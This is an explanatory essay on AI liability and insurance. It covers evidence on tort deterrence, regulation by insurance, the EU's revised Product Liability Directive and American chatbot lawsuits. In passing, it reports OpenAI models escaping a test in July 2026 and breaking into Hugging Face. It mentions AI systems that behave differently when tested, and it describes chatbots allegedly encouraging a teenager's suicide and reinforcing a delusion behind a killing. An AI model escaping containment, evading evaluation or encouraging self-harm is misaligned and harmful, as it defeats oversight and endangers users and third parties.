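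Existing law is another obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. The $20 million awards in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it can't override the limit on multiples by statute, because that limit comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

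Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that some developers will press on regardless of liability. Weil, whose 2024 essay was prompted by their article, replies that developers respond to the damages they expect, and that legislation could settle those expectations before anyone sues. If developers underestimate the risk, he argues, compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious party, the insurer. He admits that this requirement makes his proposal partly advance regulation, since a developer without cover could not release its model.

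Weil acknowledges further limits to liability. A developer might move abroad, and a government that took over AI development would respond more to politics than to damages. Races between companies may also need remedies besides liability.

### What happened when doctors' liability fell

Both the basic model and Weil's proposal assume that people take more care when they expect to pay more for harm. Because researchers can't randomly assign liability to companies, they study what happens when a law changes it in some places and not in others. Most of these studies are about American medicine.

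Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, examined whether hospitals in those states then became less safe. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a cap with the change over the same years in states that did not. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between those changes is the effect of the cap.

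The data covered 22 kinds of preventable harm to hospital patients in 31 states between 1999 and 2010. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that, in a 2020 version of the study, preventable harm rose by 16 percent after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31 percent. An earlier version had put the rise in harm at 10 to 15 percent. The caps had no detectable effect on deaths.

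The direction of the effect fits the economic model, but its size is surprising. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the early version for Jotwell in 2015, noted that only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, so *q* is tiny. Insurers pay most of the awards, and a doctor's premiums usually don't depend on her own record. She therefore has little financial reason to change her behaviour, yet in percentage terms harm rose about half as much as payouts fell. Doctors may have been reacting to perceived liability, since Engstrom cites evidence that they respond more to it than to actual liability. Zabinski and Black also raise the possibility that something else changed in those five states. The records are imperfect too, because hospitals compile them for billing and they miss some injuries.

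Most other studies have found no clear effect. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most showed no significant link between greater malpractice liability and better care. Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small or too narrow to detect a link. He says that in all but one of the studies of legal reforms, the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell, though each was too imprecise to be convincing alone.

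*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) is less favourable to liability. It reviews more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce health spending and attract doctors without harming patients. On this view, much of what doctors did under the threat of lawsuits was "defensive medicine", meaning tests and treatments that protected the doctor more than the patient. The review has not been peer reviewed. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported it, but the conclusions are the reviewers' own.

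Their results for care outside obstetrics are more mixed than this summary suggests. Among the better-designed studies of caps, two found fewer accidental deaths and several found no change. One found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a finding of no change can mean either that caps had no effect or that the data were too noisy to show one. If liability mainly affects non-fatal injuries, studies of deaths would tend to miss the effect.

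The review includes a study by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena of states that raised the standard of care that courts expected of doctors. Preventable complications fell where care had been poor, but not where it was already good. This finding is especially relevant to the choice between liability and stated rules, because negligence law worked much like a stated rule here and seems to have helped where doctors had obvious room to improve.

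Car accidents provide another test, because several places replaced lawsuits between drivers with "no-fault" insurance, which pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. According to Engstrom, some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in Quebec and New Zealand, while others found no effect in American states. Drivers have strong reasons to avoid crashes regardless of the law, since they may be injured themselves, but a company's managers often face no such danger from its products.

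### Lawsuits over medical devices

Evidence from medical devices shows that liability can drive useful suppliers out of a market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case that began with artificial jaw joints. The leading model, made by Vitek, turned out to have serious defects, and the company went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits at about the same time. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone decided that selling to implant makers was not worth the risk, and many stopped.

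Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals over them might have reduced demand directly. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990. It fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This supports the view that the loss of suppliers, rather than a general loss of interest in implants, caused the decline.

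Implants were a tiny part of the polymer makers' business, so they left the implant market readily and hardly suffered. A supplier weighs its expected legal costs against its own profit and ignores the much larger benefit that patients get from heart valves and artificial hips. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered after four or five years.

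This is evidence against placing heavy liability on a supplier of a general-purpose input who earns little from the risky use, but it is much weaker evidence against liability for the company that designs the finished product. Patents also measure invention, and Galasso and Luo didn't estimate how many injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached the market. They suggest that the same problem might arise in AI, since many start-ups depend on large suppliers and could go bankrupt before paying a claim.

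Their 2024 study looks at lawsuits against device makers themselves. It follows 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and compares the products they submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the mass lawsuits they faced. While a lawsuit was active, about seven years on average, the sued company was about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product of the same type. For its competitors in that type of product, the drop was about half as large. Submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the companies did not cut back on inventing.

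The products they did introduce seem to have been safer. Devices launched during the litigation had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and those reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Devices launched afterwards did better still. During the lawsuits, the companies also filed a larger share of safety-related patents. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so some of the fall in reports could reflect lower sales. The patent evidence doesn't have this weakness, but it only measures how much effort the companies put into safety.

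Galasso and Luo also found that deterrence depends on what the public can see. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems in a separate, unpublished database, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. More public reports about a device made a lawsuit more likely, but extra reports in the hidden database made no difference, because lawyers can't sue over injuries they don't know about. An order to publish incident reports is a stated rule, yet it may increase *q* more than any change in the law of damages.

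### Oil tankers after 1990

Oil shipping seems at first an even better example of liability making an industry safer. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act made shipowners and operators strictly liable for clean-up costs and damages up to a limit based on the ship's size. The limit did not apply if they had been grossly negligent or broken a federal safety rule. Operators also had to prove that they could pay up to the limit, which partly solved the judgment-proof problem. Tankers spilled far less oil in American waters in the following decades.

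But the same Act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out most single-hulled tankers by 2015. A second hull keeps oil in after many collisions and groundings, whatever the owner expects to pay in damages. Navigation equipment also improved over the same period. The fall in spills is good evidence that these changes worked as a whole, but not of how much liability contributed. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to compare ships that faced the same hull rules but different liability.

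### Is product liability worth its cost?

Some economists doubt that liability adds much safety in industries where companies already have other reasons to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that companies lose sales when their products hurt people, and that regulators already set safety standards for many products. In their 2009 summary, they conclude that research had not found a significant improvement in product safety from liability. They also consider compensation a weak justification for liability, because many victims already receive money from their own insurers.

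Polinsky and Shavell weigh these limited benefits against the cost of lawsuits. They estimate that for every dollar a victim receives from a company, the two sides and the courts together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses, on average. Society could still gain if the threat of paying prevented enough accidents, but they think it usually doesn't for widely sold products.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence falls far short of proving that liability adds nothing to safety. They also accused Polinsky and Shavell of ignoring other benefits of letting injured people sue, and called the case for some form of product liability "really quite easy".

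The reply is right that failing to find a deterrent effect doesn't prove there is none, particularly when regulation and reputation change at the same time as liability. The later evidence on medical devices also suggests that lawsuits can improve safety even in a heavily regulated industry. But that evidence doesn't show that the improvement was worth the legal bills and delayed products, so Polinsky and Shavell's objection about cost remains unanswered.

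Their doubts apply least to products with weak market pressure and regulation, and they accept that liability may be desirable for these. Harm to strangers is the clearest case of weak market pressure. A hospital that distrusts a heart valve can buy another, but someone injured by a terrorist who had help from an AI model was probably never the developer's customer, so she had no business to withdraw and no chance to negotiate a contract. Weil and Arnold consider liability most useful for harms like this. They also expect excessive litigation to be less of a problem with extreme harms, which are rare and easy to recognise, than in medicine, where patients often get worse even when their doctors do everything right.

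## Can insurers do the work of a regulator?

When a company harms someone, its insurer usually pays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates that liability insurers make about 90 percent of all payments to tort victims. The company has already paid its premium, so the threat of damages makes it more careful only if the insurer passes that pressure on. Weil's plan to make AI developers buy liability cover depends on insurers doing this. Legal scholars call the idea "regulation by insurance" and disagree about how often it works.

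### How an insurer changes what its client does

Suppose a company stores chemicals, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a fire that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. Sprinklers would cost $60,000 a year and halve that chance. If the company has no insurance but could pay the damages, sprinklers cut its expected payments by $100,000 a year, so it installs them.

Now suppose the company buys full cover for a flat $220,000 a year. The insurer pays for any fire, so sprinklers would save the company nothing and it doesn't install them. Economists call this loss of care "moral hazard".

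The insurer can respond by basing the premium on the risk. If it offers the same cover for $120,000 to clients with sprinklers, the company again gains $100,000 by spending $60,000. The discount only makes sense if the sprinklers exist and work, so the insurer sends an inspector. It can also make working sprinklers a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the company switched them off. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays itself, helps less in this case, because with a deductible of $2 million the sprinklers would save the company only $20,000 a year.

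Insurers can also exclude a particular hazard, such as the most explosive chemicals, which leaves the client to bear that risk or stop the activity. An insurer with many similar clients may pay for safety research, because an improvement such as a better sprinkler would save it money on every policy. American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

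Finally, an insurer can refuse to cover a client at all. This can shut down a business that needs insurance to operate. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers with liability cover, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a research institute in Washington.)

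In the chemical company's case, the insurer only restores the care the company would have taken without insurance. Trout concludes that insurance can improve on liability alone only where companies would otherwise take too little care. One example is a judgment-proof company. If the chemical company had assets of only $3 million, sprinklers would save it $30,000 a year and it wouldn't buy them. If a law required it to carry $10 million of cover, its insurer would offer it the $100,000 discount. Companies may also spend too little on safety research that competitors can copy, or have managers who are too optimistic about rare disasters.

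The evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer still. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers bought car insurance. Insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Trout argues that this is because insurers work hardest on policies that could cost them a great deal at once. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than the rest.

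### Losses that are hard to price

Insurers can predict their losses when they cover many clients whose accidents are unrelated. If 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million, the insurer should expect to pay about $100 million a year, and in most years the total will be within $10 million of that.

But suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a fault in it harms them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year. The insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it needs access to $10 billion to pay the claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

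Rare losses are hard to price, even when they are independent, because insurers have so little experience of them. The chance of going ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent if the annual risk is 1 in 100, and 99 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely help an insurer tell which risk it is covering, although the right premium is ten times higher for the first than for the second.

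Insurers do worst with losses they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The COVID-19 pandemic caused few problems for life insurers, who had modelled pandemics for years, but it surprised business interruption insurers. Trout infers that insurers price uncertain risks reasonably well once they have noticed them. He adds that governments and markets failed to foresee the same events.

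### What insurance did for nuclear safety

Nuclear power is the main success story for people who favour regulation by insurance. In the 1950s insurers would not offer affordable cover for a reactor accident, and electricity companies would not build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps what they can owe the public after an accident.

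The cover comes in layers. The amounts below are from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, except the surcharge total, which is 95 times the charge per reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Private insurers, funded by annual premiums | $500 million |
| Secondary | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
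| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5 percent more, or $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress must consider whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

The primary layer rose from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Adjusted for inflation, though, it is not much larger than in 1957.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool formed by ordinary insurance companies, provides the primary layer of liability insurance. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it rates poorly. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It covers the operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant, rather than harm to the public. The operators also run a peer inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,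 whose inspection teams include engineers on loan from other plants. It normally keeps its safety scores private. The operators founded both the mutual and the inspection body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers probably helped, but how much is unknown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected the same plants throughout, and the peer inspectors, who are not insurers, began work at about the same time as the mutual. There is also no comparable group of uninsured plants against which to measure the insurers' effect.

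There is better evidence that the insurers could recognise risk. The ratings behind American Nuclear Insurers' surcharges correlate with the Commission's reports and with the peer inspectors' private scores. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming roughly one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Some of that accuracy may have been luck, since insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so a high premium doesn't always mean a high estimate of the risk.

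In the secondary layer, all operators pay the same amount per reactor, whoever caused the accident. A company with one reactor would therefore save only about 1 percent of that layer's cost by preventing an accident at its own plant, which is a weak financial reason to be careful. But it would pay just as much for an accident at any of the other 94 reactors, so it makes sense for companies in that position to inspect one another.

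### Why cyber insurance disappointed

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff base their doubts about AI insurance on the record of cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers have tried for more than two decades to make companies' computer systems safer and have largely failed.

The insurers began with too little data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data, but they could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. Insurers' own claims records went out of date as attackers changed tactics. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

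Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. More thorough checks would have annoyed clients, who could go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. This amounts to charging the flat $220,000 in the chemical company example.

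Even insurers that wanted to require safeguards often didn't know which ones to demand. They could have learned which ones worked from their claims files, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept such details out of the record because victims might use them in court against the client. This made later attacks harder to prevent.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and in some respects worse ones. Many AI incidents don't have to be reported, and an insurer may never learn that an attacker used AI to write the malware behind a claim. There is little agreement about which safeguards work, and a few companies supply the models that everyone else uses. They make an exception for harms such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For most other harms, they would rather have governments require companies to report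 incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

### Trout's reply

Trout disputes most of this in both of his papers. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, but he completed the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

Trout responds to the shortage of data by arguing that every new risk lacks a history of losses, and that AI is easier to study than early nuclear power. Testers can attack a live AI system and record how it fails, which costs far less than stress-testing a nuclear plant. This works for faults that testers know how to provoke, but is less useful for a system that behaves differently when tested, or for harm that arises only after thousands of companies have connected a model to their own software.

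Trout takes the pace of change more seriously. He responds that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. If so, Schwarcz and Wolff may be describing the market's early years. But the dispute is over whether these insurers' clients suffer fewer attacks, and Trout offers no figures showing that they do.

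Trout shows that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017, despite two huge attacks, insurers paid out only 32 percent of what they collected in premiums, less than the 40 to 60 percent they usually aim for. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home. The pandemic can't explain all of those losses if the ransomware wave began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report. In any case, an insurer can profit by charging enough and excluding the worst disasters, as Trout acknowledges, without making anyone safer.

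Trout thinks crude premiums could still do some good. Even if an insurer can't tell which developer is more careful, it can charge more to a developer that deploys its systems more widely. This would discourage companies from expanding too fast, much as strict liability discourages risky activity. The effect depends on how large the premium is relative to the company's spending. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is unlikely to slow a company that spends tens of billions on computing power. The policy's conditions would probably influence such a company more than its price.

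The two sides mostly agree that insurers will pay for legal defences instead of safety when the defences are cheaper. Trout accepts this, but would make the defences less useful by requiring disclosure and by holding developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes. He points to workers' compensation, under which American employers have paid for injuries at work regardless of fault since the 1910s. Insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. But factories changed in many other ways in that period, so insurers can claim only part of the credit.

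Trout and his opponents differ most over catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff see the possibility of enormous losses as a reason for insurers to stay away. Trout sees it as the best reason to involve them, because an insurer that stands to lose billions must study the danger before any claims come in. These views are compatible, since insurers would avoid covering such losses if they could but might manage the risk well if they had to cover them.

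### The market in 2026

So far most insurers are trying to avoid covering AI losses. More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to state regulators to exclude these losses from their business policies, according to CSIS. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. The regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests by April 2026. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Many existing policies still cover AI losses without mentioning AI.

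Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An exclusion this broad doesn't push companies towards safer AI, because it applies equally to companies that test their systems carefully and those that don't. It may discourage some companies from using AI at all. CSIS calls this regulating by withdrawal.

A small group of insurers and specialist firms does sell AI cover.

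| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported limit per client |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed standard | Not given |
| Armilla AI, backed by Lloyd's syndicates | Errors, invented answers, underperformance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents that pass its own safety standard, with checks every quarter | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not given |
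| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies with their own models | Not given |

AIUC's policy comes closest to regulation, because a client that fails the checks can lose its cover. CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters now ask clients how they govern their use of AI before agreeing to cover them.

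Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough cover for the claims they face. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, while facing lawsuits that could cost billions. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it gives no outsider a reason to check the company's safety.

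The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think this alarm is exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and that a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Its research had funding from Fathom, a group that promotes licensed private auditors for AI. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about ordinary business losses, catastrophes would remain a problem, because cyber policies still mostly exclude them or limit cover.

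### Should the law require cover?

Weil and Trout both want governments to make frontier developers buy insurance, since neither expects the market to cover catastrophes by itself. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares compulsory insurance with proposals for private auditors whom the state would license but developers would choose and pay. He expects such auditors to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose which agency rated them, and the agencies competed by giving generous ratings.

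An insurer would lose money if it approved a dangerous developer. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for the fires. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but it can remain strict because their customers want safe products. AI developers face less of this pressure from customers because much of the harm would fall on other people.

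Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and the insurers would judge the technology. Policies would last a year. The insurer would reassess the risk after a new training run or the public release of a model's parameters. Developers that were hard to evaluate would pay more, giving them a reason to be open with the insurer.

Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgment, however. Cyber insurers still relied on questionnaires. Before 2008, AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, guaranteed mortgage securities because it thought the guarantees carried almost no risk, and the American government had to rescue it. Developers would also choose their insurers, so an insurer could win business by asking few questions, just as an auditor could. Frequent accidents would eventually make that insurer lose money, but if accidents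 were rare, it might collect premiums for years before the losses came.

Weil concedes that insurance alone can't deal with the most extreme risks. A catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer hardly affects the premium, so for such risks the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He would also consider making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as nuclear operators do. He expects many precautions against smaller accidents to prevent larger ones too. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil notes that the weak containment behind this fairly harmless break-in could also lead to a disaster.

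Trout tries to solve the problem of lenient insurers by having a single insurer. He would require each of a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and chemical weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not count. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, which would leave the developers to form a mutual like the one nuclear operators have. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to set up a joint pool. A single insurer would not lose clients to a less demanding rival, and it would keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for.

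But a single insurer could also hold safety back. Courts applying negligence often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping the industry's usual safety standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. A mutual would also need its members to tell one another about their mistakes. Most electricity companies in 1979 lost little by doing this because they served separate territories, but frontier developers compete for the same customers.

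## Who pays today when a frontier AI system causes harm?

An insurer pays victims only if the law makes its client liable. Weil wants frontier developers to be strictly liable, but neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted that rule. A European claimant normally must prove that the product was defective. An American claimant must prove a defect or a lack of reasonable care, under the law of whichever state governs the case.

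### The European Union's new directive

The EU adopted its first product liability directive in 1985, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, settles the question by listing software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software supplied through the cloud, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

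The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later update may bring an older product under the new rules. AI developers update their products often, so courts will probably have to decide how large an update must be to do this.

Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it, how well it resists cyberattack, and how its ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. An AI developer therefore pays only if a court decides that its system should have been safer, so claimants still face some of the difficulty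 of a negligence claim.

Suppose a family buys an AI agent to organise its computer files, and the agent deletes the family's photographs. The family can't examine the model or the developer's test results. But if it can show that its claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence to be in a form that people can understand, which matters when it consists of millions of lines of logs.

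The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer withholds the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage of a kind that typically follows from it.

Another presumption applies when the technology is so complex that the family would still find it excessively difficult to prove its case. The family then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The presumption should help most in countries such as Germany, where courts ordinarily require something close to certainty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but together they raise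 the chance that a company pays for a harm it caused.

The developer's most important defence is to prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This could protect frontier developers in particular, because nobody can yet predict reliably what a new model will do. However, the defence depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the developer knew. It must also hold for the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can send out updates, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A developer that leaves a flawed model running after researchers have published the flaw would therefore struggle to use the defence.

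### Which losses the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that nobody uses for professional purposes. The family could claim the cost of recovering its photographs, but a bakery could not claim for an order book that the same agent deleted. Hugging Face could not have claimed for the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, because it is a company.

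The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, damaged reputations or discrimination. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any business, although a company that builds such software into its own product may be liable for it.

Chatbots raise a harder question because, according to The Legal 500, information such as an e-book is not a product. If a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a drug, the user will say the software is defective. The developer may reply that the software worked and the user's complaint is about information. Courts have not settled which description is right.

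If a defect and a third party's wrongdoing together cause harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. A software company therefore doesn't pay less because a hacker exploited a security hole. The victim must still prove the defect, and a court might not call a model defective merely because a fraudster used it to write a convincing letter. The directive also overrides any contract, including terms of service, that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

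### Late and uneven national laws

A directive requires national legislatures to change their law, and many were late in doing so. The law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), describes the situation in late summer 2026.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
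| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The Irish government said it would meet the December deadline, but Matheson reported on 4 December that the government had not published a draft. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law. If a country is late, an injured person has to sue under the old national rules, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

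The national laws will also differ, although the EU meant them to be nearly identical. Finland will not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose to make the presumption for complex cases easier for claimants to use than the directive's wording suggests, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

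In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that fall outside product liability. It was meant to help people who sue under national law, where they usually have to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) connects the decision with a wider worry about over-regulation, which grew as the United States moved towards deregulation. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an AI system must therefore rely on national law and on the EU's separate rules against discrimination and misuse of data.

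Britain is further behind. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### American chatbot cases

American claimants sue mostly under state law. They must show that the developer breached a duty of care to them or sold a defective product, and that this caused their injury. The developer may answer that somebody misused the product. It may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post on them.

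Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was the first major test of duty and defect. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could owe a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. American law therefore has the same uncertainty about information as the European directive.

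The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that their output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which had close business ties to the company. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

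A suit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to prove causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. A European court could also reduce an award because of the injured person's own fault, but it would first ask whether the use was foreseeable. It is foreseeable that teenagers in distress will confide in chatbots.

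OpenAI also relied on Section 230. The law protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided, so the defence looks weaker for a chatbot, which composes its own answers, than for a social network. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. A developer can still argue that the answer came from the user's prompt and other people's text. The Florida ruling doesn't address this question, because Character Technologies didn't use the defence when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

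Victims who never used the model face a further obstacle when a user deliberately harms them. American courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusion that she was conspiring against him. Adams had never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, so they are unlikely to bind her estate, but the estate may have to show that the killing was foreseeable. It can point to long conversations in which the son revealed his delusions. The victim of a terrorist who asked a model a few innocent-looking questions would have much less evidence that the developer should have foreseen the attack.

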